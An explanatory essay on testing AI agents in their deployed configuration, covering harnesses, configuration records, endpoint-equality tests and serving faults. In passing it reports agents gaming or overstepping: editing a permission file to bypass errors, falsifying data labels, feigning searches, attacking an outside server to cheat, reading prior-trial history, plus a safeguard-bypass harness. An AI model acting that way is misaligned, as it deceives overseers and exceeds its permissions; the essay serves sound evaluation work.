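# Testing AI Agents in the Configuration That Will Be Deployed: Recorded and Live Evaluations

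## What is tested when an AI agent is evaluated

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. It works step by step until the task ends or something stops it. Companies evaluate agents before release to learn what they can do and how often they go wrong. With a chatbot, evaluators could test the model by sending a prompt and judging the answer. An agent's behaviour also depends on the software around the model, its tools and the protections that limit it, so a result for one combination may be a poor guide to another, even when both carry the same model's name.

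The *candidate* is the system that a company proposes to release, consisting of one model in one configuration. *Configuration* means everything besides the model's name that determines how the system runs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, uses the word in a similar sense. An evaluation is *candidate-bound* (not an established term) if its result applies to one identified candidate and nobody assumes that it holds for another. Evaluators often test a *proxy*, a system that stands in for the candidate, such as an earlier *checkpoint* (a version of the model's weights saved during training) or the final model in simpler software than its users will get.

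### The agent loop

The software that turns a model into an agent is its *harness*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the most popular definition as an equation, agent = model + harness, and quotes V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain: "If you're not the model, you're the harness." The word also has an older use, which causes some confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces it to the scripts programmers use to test ordinary software, and from there to the evaluation harness, which gives a model a set of tasks and grades the results from outside. An agent's harness is part of what an evaluation harness tests.

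In a hypothetical example, a company runs a software-maintenance agent with four tools: a file tool, a shell for running commands, an issue tracker and email. The agent picks up bug reports, fixes the code and writes to the developers concerned. The company is about to move the agent to a new model.

Suppose a report comes in that the nightly build has failed. The agent can then follow the sequence that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt opens with a system message (whose content the provider's server controls), the tool definitions and a set of instructions. It then includes a description of the permissions and the sandbox (the isolated area in which shell commands run), any further instructions from the developer or user, the working directory and, last, the request.

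The model reads this text and produces either a closing message or a tool call, here a request to run the test suite in the shell. The harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The output shows a failing test, so the model calls the file tool to change a line and then runs the tests again. A message without a tool call ends the turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so the history may grow too long for the model to take in. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, and the model works from that list afterwards. This is called *compaction*.

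Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the loop with an explicit check between what the model proposes and what happens. In simplified notation, one step is:

$$p \sim \pi(o, m), \qquad a = V(p), \qquad E_{\text{next}} = T(E, a)$$

The model π receives an observation *o* and any memories *m* that the harness has retrieved, and produces a proposal *p*. The verifiers *V* check the proposal and let through an action *a*, which the tools *T* execute, changing the environment *E*. Two agents built on the same model can therefore make the same proposal and do different things. For example, if both propose deleting a directory, one may delete it while the other receives an error message, which becomes part of its next input.

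Permissions and many *safeguards* act at that check. Safeguards are the filters, monitors, approval steps and blocks that a company places around a model. Trivedy's definition would make them part of the harness, but counting them separately is more useful because evaluators often want to switch them off and leave the harness running. Counted this way, the maintenance agent's configuration has eight parts. All the numbers are invented.

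| Part | In the maintenance agent | Where it enters the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The new model's release version | Every model output |
| Serving settings | Medium reasoning effort, at most 8,000 tokens per output | Every model output |
| System prompt | 900 words on coding rules and whom to notify | The start of every prompt |
| Harness | Notes kept between sessions, compaction at 150,000 tokens, three retries after a failed call | Before each output, and again after each tool response |
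| Tools | Files, shell, issue tracker, email | Definitions in the prompt, responses after each call |
| Permissions | Writing only inside the repository, no network access from the shell, email to staff only | Between a tool call and its execution |
| Safeguards | A second model that screens shell commands, human approval before a merge | Between a tool call and its execution |
| Budget | 200 tool calls or two hours | The end of the run |

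The parts are less separable than they look in the table. Codex includes instructions written for particular models, so by default changing the model also changes the instructions. Its sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits, and those servers can change their list of tools during a session. If the maintenance agent got its email tool from an outside server, the sandbox would not restrict its use of email, and the configuration could change without any action by the company.

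### Two kinds of closeness

A run produces a *trace*, the stored record of its messages, tool calls, tool responses and, where available, the model's reasoning. It also changes the environment. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent's trace may end with a statement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. For the maintenance agent, the outcome is the state of the repository, the tracker and several people's inboxes.

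A *recorded test* starts from a trace of real use and does not let the candidate act on the real systems involved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) built one at OpenAI, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took de-identified conversations with a model already in use, kept the opening part (the *prefix*) fixed, and had the unreleased model generate the next response, which is called *resampling*. In a *live test*, the candidate's actions run on working systems, either isolated copies or the real ones. This produces a real outcome to inspect, but Williams and colleagues note that a live test on production systems could cause the leak or damaging change it is meant to forecast. Their own method has a different limitation, since a recording contains no tool response to a command that the earlier model never ran.

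The word "realistic" covers two separate properties of a test. One is how closely the tested system matches the candidate. The other is how closely the test environment matches deployment, which is called the environment's *fidelity*. The environment includes more than the task. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts its starting state, such as the file structure, caches and mock services, as part of an agent test's input. Five common tests compare roughly as follows on the two properties.

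| Test | Tested system compared with the candidate | Surroundings compared with deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Usually far: the model alone, often without tools | Far: written questions and no working systems |
| Benchmark in a container | Often the right model in the benchmark's own harness | Partly close: commands really run, on somebody else's code |
| Resampled sessions | Close if serving settings and harness match production | Close up to the end of the prefix, reconstructed after it |
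| Isolated copy | Can be the whole candidate | As close as the copy, with nobody real at the other end |
| Limited release | The candidate itself | Deployment itself, for a small share of the work |

A fixed prompt set is suited to testing what a model knows, but it is a poor guide to what an agent will do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues against using such question-and-answer sets to infer a model's tendencies in deployment. A benchmark in a container (a sealed software environment that evaluators can rebuild for every run) is a live test by the definition above, since the commands execute. Its score still reflects the model and harness together, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, emphasizes. If the company runs its exact candidate on a public set of coding problems, it tests the right system, but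 without the tracker full of half-finished tickets or the colleagues to email that the agent would have in deployment. If it runs last month's checkpoint on a faithful copy of its own repository, the surroundings are realistic but the system is out of date. A close match to deployment in either the system or the surroundings does not make up for a mismatch in the other.

An isolated copy can bring both close, but it has to be built and maintained, and each run has to start clean. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left from earlier trials. A copy may also contain cues that let a model recognise that it is being tested. A limited release avoids the need for a copy but puts a few real users at risk. It is also slow, as Anthropic estimates that a comparison on live traffic takes days or weeks to reach statistical significance.

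### Which system to test depends on the claim

Evaluators should not always aim for the bottom row of that table, because much of what people want to know about a model is not about the deployed product. *Best Practice* (2026), a joint document from ten governmental members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, bases every choice in an evaluation on its purpose. It calls for protocols that allow comparison between models and also reflect conditions of use, but acknowledges that using the same prompt for every model may fail to show what a given model can do. OpenAI's playbook makes the same point more concretely by sorting claims into three kinds and matching each to a different set-up.

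**Capability under strong elicitation.** *Elicitation* means trying to draw out a system's strongest performance or worst failure. Suppose the company wants to know whether the new model could find and exploit a serious hole in its code if a determined person directed it. Testing the maintenance agent as deployed would not settle this, because the limit of 200 tool calls would cut attempts short, the monitor would block others, and a refusal would not show whether the model had the ability. OpenAI calls for the strongest credible set-up, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ, and wants reports to state how many samples refusals compromised. Switching the safeguards off is often the cleaner solution. A genuine success in any credible set-up shows the capability, but how strongly a failure suggests its absence depends on how much effort went into elicitation.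 Where scores still rise with more budget, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound.

The deployed set-up has some role even in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice requires elicitation that matches both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. These can involve very different harnesses, in which case one run will not meet both requirements. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, the interface users are likely to rely on.

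To show that one model outperforms another, evaluators have to hold other things equal, and the best way may be to run both models in a shared harness, even if neither will be deployed with it. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, uses a common task suite and a small set of reusable harnesses. When it changed its testing infrastructure, it reported the change and reran the models. Evaluators have to judge how much to equalise. *When Agents Fail* (2026) matched tool permissions, budgets and the conditions for ending a run, but left each harness its own prompts, context management and control loop. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) paired nine models with five harnesses and counted each pairing as a separate system, 45 in all, which seems right.

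Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, explain why a ranking from one shared harness may fail to transfer. Write *B*(*M*, *H*) for the score of model *M* in harness *H*. The variation in scores then splits into a part due to models, a part due to harnesses and an interaction between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb E_H[B]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb E_M[B]\big] + \mathrm{Var}(M \times H)$$

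The effect of a harness depends on the model. A harness that makes the model check its own work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one, so it can change which of the two ranks higher. Zhang and colleagues accept a single fixed harness as long as evaluators disclose it and readers take the ranking as valid for that harness alone. The alternative is to test every model in every harness, which takes many runs. The cross-benchmark summary in *When Agents Fail* covers 35,472 scheduled attempts. The company with the maintenance agent needs far fewer, because it only has to compare the old and new models in its own harness, each with the instructions it would ship with. That comparison measures the effect of the upgrade, and the company doesn't need to know which model is better in general.

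**Safeguard robustness.** The test must use the deployed safeguards, but the rest of the set-up should match what the attacker could use. OpenAI gives the example of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose experts used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted a reusable bypass pattern and preserved it from turn to turn. A test with plain prompts would have supported only a claim about resistance to simple attacks. OpenAI adds that an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger. For the maintenance agent, the right set-up depends on who the attacker is. An employee with direct access to the model could bring a custom harness. An outsider who can only file bug reports could hide instructions in one, and a test of that attack should include the company's own harness, because the harness controls how the text reaches the model and what the model can do next.

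**Frequency in use.** A company releasing an agent may care most about how often it will do something unwanted, which OpenAI's three kinds of claim don't cover. Evaluators call this *propensity*, in contrast to capability. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it in relation to deployment conditions, and it is the only one of the four kinds of claim that always requires testing the exact deployed configuration. The frequency depends on both how often the agent reaches a situation and what it does there. Suppose the maintenance agent handles 10,000 sessions a month, 800 of them reach a permission error that persists through all three retries, and in one of every 40 such sessions the agent edits the permission file to get round the error. These invented numbers give 20 incidents a month. A test harness that stops at the first error would record none, whichever model was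 tested. Switching off the safeguards also distorts the count, even if only attempts are counted, because a blocked call returns a message that affects the model's next output.

The forecasts by Williams and colleagues support this, though mainly for chat traffic at one company. Their largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they also resampled GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that the model and the traffic both matched deployment and only the test environment differed. That difference was the main source of the largest errors. Had the test matched deployment perfectly, they calculate, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They suspect the main cause was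 that the tests used a different sampling pipeline from the one that served real users, a configuration detail that few evaluation reports would include.

No agreed protocol for this kind of claim exists yet. In a footnote, OpenAI's playbook explicitly leaves open how outside evaluators should test propensity, and warns that harnesses that support longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour to look for. The International Network's document puts propensity, agentic and safeguard tests outside its scope. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that the less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more evaluation has to rely on capability. The maintenance agent's operating conditions are fairly easy to know, because the company owns the repository and the tracker and employs the people who receive the email. If the agent also wrote to suppliers whose own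 agents replied, the company would have to either simulate those agents, without assurance that the simulations behaved like the real ones, or arrange joint tests with the suppliers.

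## Identifying the candidate and checking that the tested model is the served model

To test the exact system it will deploy, a company needs a written record of the configuration and a way to check that the system answering its requests matches that record. The model's name is not enough, because one name may cover several versions, and the same version can behave differently on different servers.

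### The configuration record

In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI wants reports to identify the model, reasoning setting, tool access, harness and safeguards, along with the budget in turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost. An evaluation tied to a specific candidate also needs to record three things missing from that list: the numerical precision (how many bits the server uses for each number in the model's calculations), the serving software that loads the weights and runs the model, and the sampling settings for how the server picks each token from the model's probabilities. These omissions matter because Williams and colleagues suspected that a difference in the sampling pipeline caused their largest forecasting errors.

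Suppose the company with the maintenance agent rents its new model through a provider's API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the provider's machines. The company's record might look like this invented example.

| Field | Entry | What could change without a new entry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider's dated model name, release of 1 September | The provider could put other weights behind the name |
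| Numerical precision | Not disclosed | The provider could switch to fewer bits to save money |
| Serving software | Not disclosed; the record has the endpoint, region and test dates | Any update to the provider's servers |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.99, medium reasoning effort, 8,000 tokens per output | The provider could redefine "medium" |
| System prompt | Version 14, with a hash of the text | Nothing, if the harness checks the hash at the start of a run |
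| Harness | One commit of the company's repository, exact library versions, and a copy of the agent's saved notes | Settings that the harness fetches from a server |
| Tool schemas | A hash of the definitions of all four tools | The code behind an outside email tool |
| Permissions | A hash of the permission file, and the account the agent uses | Rights that somebody grants to that account elsewhere |
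| Safeguards | The screening model's dated name, prompt and blocking threshold | An update to the screening model |
| Budget | 200 tool calls or two hours, three retries per failed call | Slower servers, which leave time for fewer calls |

Temperature controls how often the server picks a less likely token, and top-p cuts off the least likely ones. Testers can easily forget the saved notes that the maintenance agent carries from one session to the next, but a test that starts without them evaluates a slightly different system.

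If the company downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, it could fill in the top three rows properly. For example, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes running the open-weight model Kimi K2 on the serving program vLLM, specifies release 0.11.0 of the program and the model files at one commit of their repository. In either case, the harness should write the record itself at the start of each run, because a record written afterwards will describe what people intended to run.

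### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and with a modern standard such as SHA-256, there is no known practical way to construct another file with the same hash. If today's hash of the system prompt matches the recorded one, the company can be confident that the text is identical. The same check works for open weights hundreds of gigabytes in size.

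The matching hash shows that the file's contents are the same, but not that the server loaded that file or kept the numbers at their original precision. With a rented model, the company has no file to hash and has to trust that the provider is serving the version given by the dated name. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) studied nine companies that rented out Meta's open-weight Llama models. Only two disclosed optimisations that alter a model's outputs. Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching (reusing stored answers for similar requests), and Together.ai mentioned quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits).

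Remote tools cause a related problem. Suppose the company gets its email tool from an outside server, and the server's owner changes the code so that every message also goes to the recipient's manager. The tool's definition and hash stay the same, but the agent's emails now have different consequences. The company could host its own copy of the tool, which it would then have to maintain, or send a few test messages each day and compare what arrives.

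A provider can use cryptographic methods to prove that it ran a particular model on a particular input. In 2024, Gao and colleagues considered these methods too slow for language models. One system took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by an image-recognition network with 68 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. The provider would also have to agree to take part.

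### What evaluation logs usually lack

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a way to score whether the log of a run contains enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim concerns. He defines eight properties of a decision, such as which action the agent took, which permissions were in force and what a monitor could see. For each property *p* he lists the required pieces of evidence, *R*ₚ, and scores the share that the log contains and ties to the decision:

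$$r_p = \frac{|\mathrm{present}(p)|}{|R_p|}$$

The permission property requires four pieces of information: the requested action, the verdict, the rule behind the verdict and the person or body on whose authority the agent acted. Suppose the maintenance agent's log records its request to edit a permission file and the harness's approval, but not the rule or the authority. The score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other seven properties scored 1, the average would be 0.94. Solozobov instead takes the minimum over the properties that the claim depends on, which seems right because a perfect log of tool calls cannot supply a missing rule.

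The tool he released is cruder than this design. It scores each of twelve fields in a log as 1, 0.5 or 0 and takes the average. He ran it on four logs. Two public logs, one from a coding session and one from a web-research session, both scored 0.458. A log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, scored 0.667, and a synthetic example scored 0.833. The three real logs got half marks for identifying the model because they referred to a model but didn't establish which exact version had answered. The synthetic example got full marks for this only because its author had written a hash into it by hand. Both public logs also lacked any record of retries and errors.

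The public logs had equal scores but different gaps. The coding log didn't identify who or what had scored the run, while the web-research log's record of messages and tool calls was incomplete. Solozobov scored a further synthetic pair of logs, both of the same billing conversation. The score rose from 0.542 to 0.667 when the log included a hash for the model, a description of the scorer, a named monitor and the monitor's scores.

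Four logs are far too few to say how common such gaps are. Two of the twelve fields don't come from the log, since the operator supplies one and the tool writes the other, and Solozobov acknowledges that he asserted his lists of required evidence without validating them, so I would put little weight on the totals. The missing model versions are more informative, because any reader can open a log and check whether it records one. The released tool also has no field for sampling settings or random seeds, although the design behind it lists them among the conditions for rerunning a decision.

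### Several versions under one name

Even a complete record is of limited use if it describes a version that is never released. This risk is especially high for outside testers, because developers often give them access while the model is still changing. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a version that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as near-final and representative. Apollo could see the model's reasoning for two of those days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

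If every run carries the same risk, 17 cases in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.10% and 0.27%. That range reflects only chance variation at the checkpoint Apollo tested, not any changes between that checkpoint and the release, and describing the checkpoint as "representative" does not quantify those changes. Rerunning part of the task on the released version would help, but detecting rare failures takes many runs. At a rate of 0.17%, a thousand runs would produce fewer than two falsifications on average. Apollo drew little reassurance from the low rates because its testing window was short and the model often expressed awareness of being tested.

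The system card combines results from several versions and set-ups, all under the name Astra.

| Result in the system card | What the evaluators ran |
|---|---|
| Safety on difficult conversations from real use | The model without system-level safeguards |
| Safety for users under 18 | The model with the under-18 protections in place |
| Gray Swan's tests with malicious instructions hidden in content | A checkpoint with safeguards enabled |
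| Deception in coding tasks | The model without the standard developer prompt of OpenAI's own products |
| Simulated coding sessions inside OpenAI | The model in the production Codex harness, with simulated tool responses |
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | A near-final checkpoint |

OpenAI reasonably removes safeguards in some of these tests to make sure that the model's own behaviour is acceptable before anything else is added. But a company deciding whether to deploy Astra in its own agent can't take a single rate of misbehaviour from the card. It has to look for a row that closely matches its own configuration, and the card may not include one.

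Different released models can also share a name. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in its API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that ChatGPT's ordinary chat uses a slightly different version. OpenAI also warns that it ran its evaluations in a research environment or through the API, where outputs may differ slightly from those of production ChatGPT because of the system prompt and tools.

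Sometimes a score comes from more than one model. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a health benchmark, it substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5 whenever the provider refused a request. The resulting score of 58.1% therefore describes both models and the rule for switching between them. This is a fair test if customers get the same fallback, but the configuration record has to include the rule.

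Reasoning settings can be just as hard to identify. OpenAI built a test in which a model could cheat at very difficult hacking problems by attacking a server outside its assignment. The announcement gives a cheating rate of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. The effort level may explain the gap, but the announcement has only a general note that scores are "the maximum at any effort", which is hard to interpret for a test where a lower score is better.

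A well-known dispute over model versions began in April 2025, when Meta publicised the high ranking of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta released the weights of another version for download, so developers who chose Maverick for its ranking got a different model from the one people had voted on.

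Evaluators can also run the right model with the wrong settings. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, to correct a misconfiguration. Astra's score on the version for clinicians rose from 63.4 in the launch announcement to 64.7 in the corrected card. The change is small, but it widens Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. Commercial interest would not explain the mistake, since it lowered the new model's score.

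OpenAI didn't name the faulty setting in its correction notice, but a setting that affects answer length could change the score, because the benchmark deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. A system prompt that made answers about 440 characters longer without improving them would lower the score by 1.3 points, the size of the whole correction.

### The same weights on different servers

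Faults in how a provider serves a model can degrade its answers even when the weights are correct. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, none of which would have changed a hash of the weights.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones.

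The stickiness greatly affects how likely a test is to catch the problem. Suppose the maintenance agent makes 200 requests in a session and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server. If each request were misrouted independently, about 80% of sessions would contain at least one bad response. With perfectly sticky routing, only 0.8% of sessions would be affected, but nearly every response in them would come from the wrong server. A test of 100 sessions would then have about a 45% chance of missing the problem. Real routing probably fell somewhere between the two.

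On 25 August Anthropic introduced a separate misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. This affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler for the TPU chips converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the calculation then produced different answers for which token was most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it when rewriting the code in late August 2025. This change exposed a deeper bug in a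 shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial deployments missed the degradation that users were reporting. This was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault in one response may not change a task's final score. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

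The rate of misrouting also depended on how requests reached the model. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A company that tested its agent through Bedrock and then deployed it through Anthropic's own API would have tested a system with a lower rate of misrouting than the one it released. This is why the configuration record above includes the endpoint and the dates.

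With open-weight models, the problem can arise at many hosts. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2, publishes the model's weights, and other companies sell access to the model on their own servers. Moonshot launched *K2 Vendor Verifier* because users tended to compare hosts on price and speed and could overlook differences in accuracy. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the tool, the verifier sends a host the same conversations and tool definitions that Moonshot used on its own service. It then checks the host's tool calls, and the reason each response ended, against Moonshot's results.

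In the results that vLLM reproduces, Moonshot's own service ended 2,679 responses normally, 1,286 with a tool call and 35 for other reasons. All 1,286 calls had arguments in the format that the tool definition required. According to the same account, tool calling was "broken" when the published weights were first run on vLLM with its default set-up. For an agent, this kind of fault is much more serious than slightly worse wording, because a malformed shell call does nothing except use up one of the agent's retries.

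The comparison should cover how often the model calls tools as well as whether it formats the calls correctly. On 15 November 2025, Moonshot AI ran the verifier on services offering Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Moonshot's own service made 1,958 tool calls, its faster "Turbo" service made 1,984, and Fireworks, an outside host, made 1,703. All three scored 100% on format. A check for malformed calls would therefore have passed Fireworks, even though its version made about 13% fewer calls than Moonshot's. The count doesn't show whether the missing calls would have been useful, but for the maintenance agent, fewer calls could mean fewer test runs before each code change.

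Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later, expanded suite of checks. It includes competition mathematics because long answers reveal caching bugs and quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. The suite scores tool calls with F1, which drops when a host calls a tool where Moonshot's service did not, or fails to call one where Moonshot's service did. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release. A company choosing a host could ask whether the host has gone through this process, though the public prompts cover Moonshot's tools and tasks, not the company's own.

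### Why identical requests get different answers

The company cannot check a server by sending one prompt twice and comparing the answers, because the same model can give different answers. When the temperature is above zero, the server picks tokens at random. Answers still vary at temperature zero, even though the server then always takes the most probable token.

The cause is rounding. Computers round after each operation on decimal numbers, so the order of additions affects the total. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ equals 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) equals 1. The differences inside a language model are usually much smaller, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and it then generates every later token from a different text.

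Servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch is larger. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in 2025 that this dependence on batch size is the main reason servers give varying answers at temperature zero. They also showed that software that keeps the order fixed can make the answers identical, though it runs more slowly. A customer of an ordinary API cannot control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

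An agent amplifies small differences. If one changed token turns a test command into a search command, the tool response and the rest of the session will change too. Saving the random seed in the configuration record is still worthwhile, but it won't guarantee that a session can be reproduced, so the company has to compare distributions of answers instead.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

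Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test for this purpose. The user picks a set of prompts, collects several answers to each from a trusted reference *P* and from the endpoint in question *Q*, and asks whether the two sets could have come from one distribution. The test needs a measure of similarity between answers. Theirs simply counts the positions at which two answers *y* and *y′* to the same prompt have the same token (or the same character, where an API returns only text):

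$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf 1\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here *L* is the maximum length, and the user pads shorter answers to reach it. The distance between the two sources, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then, for each prompt:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb E_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb E_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The test averages this over the prompts. Suppose two reference answers agree at 14 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 16, and a mixed pair, with one answer from each source, at 11. These invented numbers give 14 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 8 before scaling. If the endpoint served the reference model, mixed pairs would agree as often as the others, and the result would be close to zero.

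To find out whether a distance of 8 is large, the user can repeatedly split all the answers at random into two groups and recompute the distance. If fewer than 5% of these distances are as large as the real one, the test rejects the hypothesis that the sources are the same. This sets the false alarm rate at about 5%, or at any other level the user chooses.

How often the test misses a difference depends on what has changed. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, its median power (the chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the simulations, it detected swaps between models from different families every time, but swaps between related Llama models only about three times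 in four. A near-final checkpoint is presumably even more similar to the released model, and so harder to distinguish from it.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on code, then tested whether its continuations of Wikipedia articles had changed. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. A provider's update meant to improve one skill may therefore be detectable in answers on unrelated subjects.

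They then applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024. Since both 16-bit and 32-bit versions are common, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both, and they lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. They flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. One of them was about as far from Meta's weights for the same Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

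These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today. Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, although the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication. A flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse. On coding problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracies differed.

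If its model is proprietary, the company with the maintenance agent has no reference weights. It can instead use answers collected during its own evaluation as the reference and repeat the test after release. This would show whether the endpoint had changed since the evaluation, but not whether the provider had served the advertised model in the first place. Weekly tests with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce one false alarm about every two years, while a 5% rate would produce two or three a year. The prompts should come from the agent's own work and include long sessions, because a test on short encyclopedia passages may miss a fault that appears only with long inputs.

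This test will probably miss intermittent faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, only two of 250 answers would be affected on average, which is too few to change the distance much. Continuous checks on production traffic, which Anthropic adopted, are better suited to finding these faults.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combines this equality test with LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that tries to identify the model behind an endpoint from its responses. The paper examines "shadow APIs", services that claim to give access to well-known models outside the official channels. The researchers ran the equality test on three services, covering eight model configurations. At one service, both methods gave evidence that the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were not behaving like the official ones. The researchers warn that a pass doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because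 the test only covers the prompts in the sample. A dishonest service could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, so a company auditing a service should mix its own unpublished prompts into ordinary traffic.

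## How much results change with the harness, tools and safeguards

Even when the model stays the same, the rest of the configuration can change a score by anything from a point or two to most of the scale. Chance explains some of the smaller differences. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, using three models and two harnesses. If an evaluator tries each problem only once, as most papers do, the score can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even with the temperature set to zero, the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points. Showing that a component adds two points to a score therefore requires repeated runs.

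### Context management

A model's only information about the task is what the harness puts in each prompt, so some of the largest measured effects come from what the harness keeps and discards.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, scored by how many actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness leaves the model to decide what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is large at every setting.

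| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The higher scores also cost less. At maximum effort, the run cost $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

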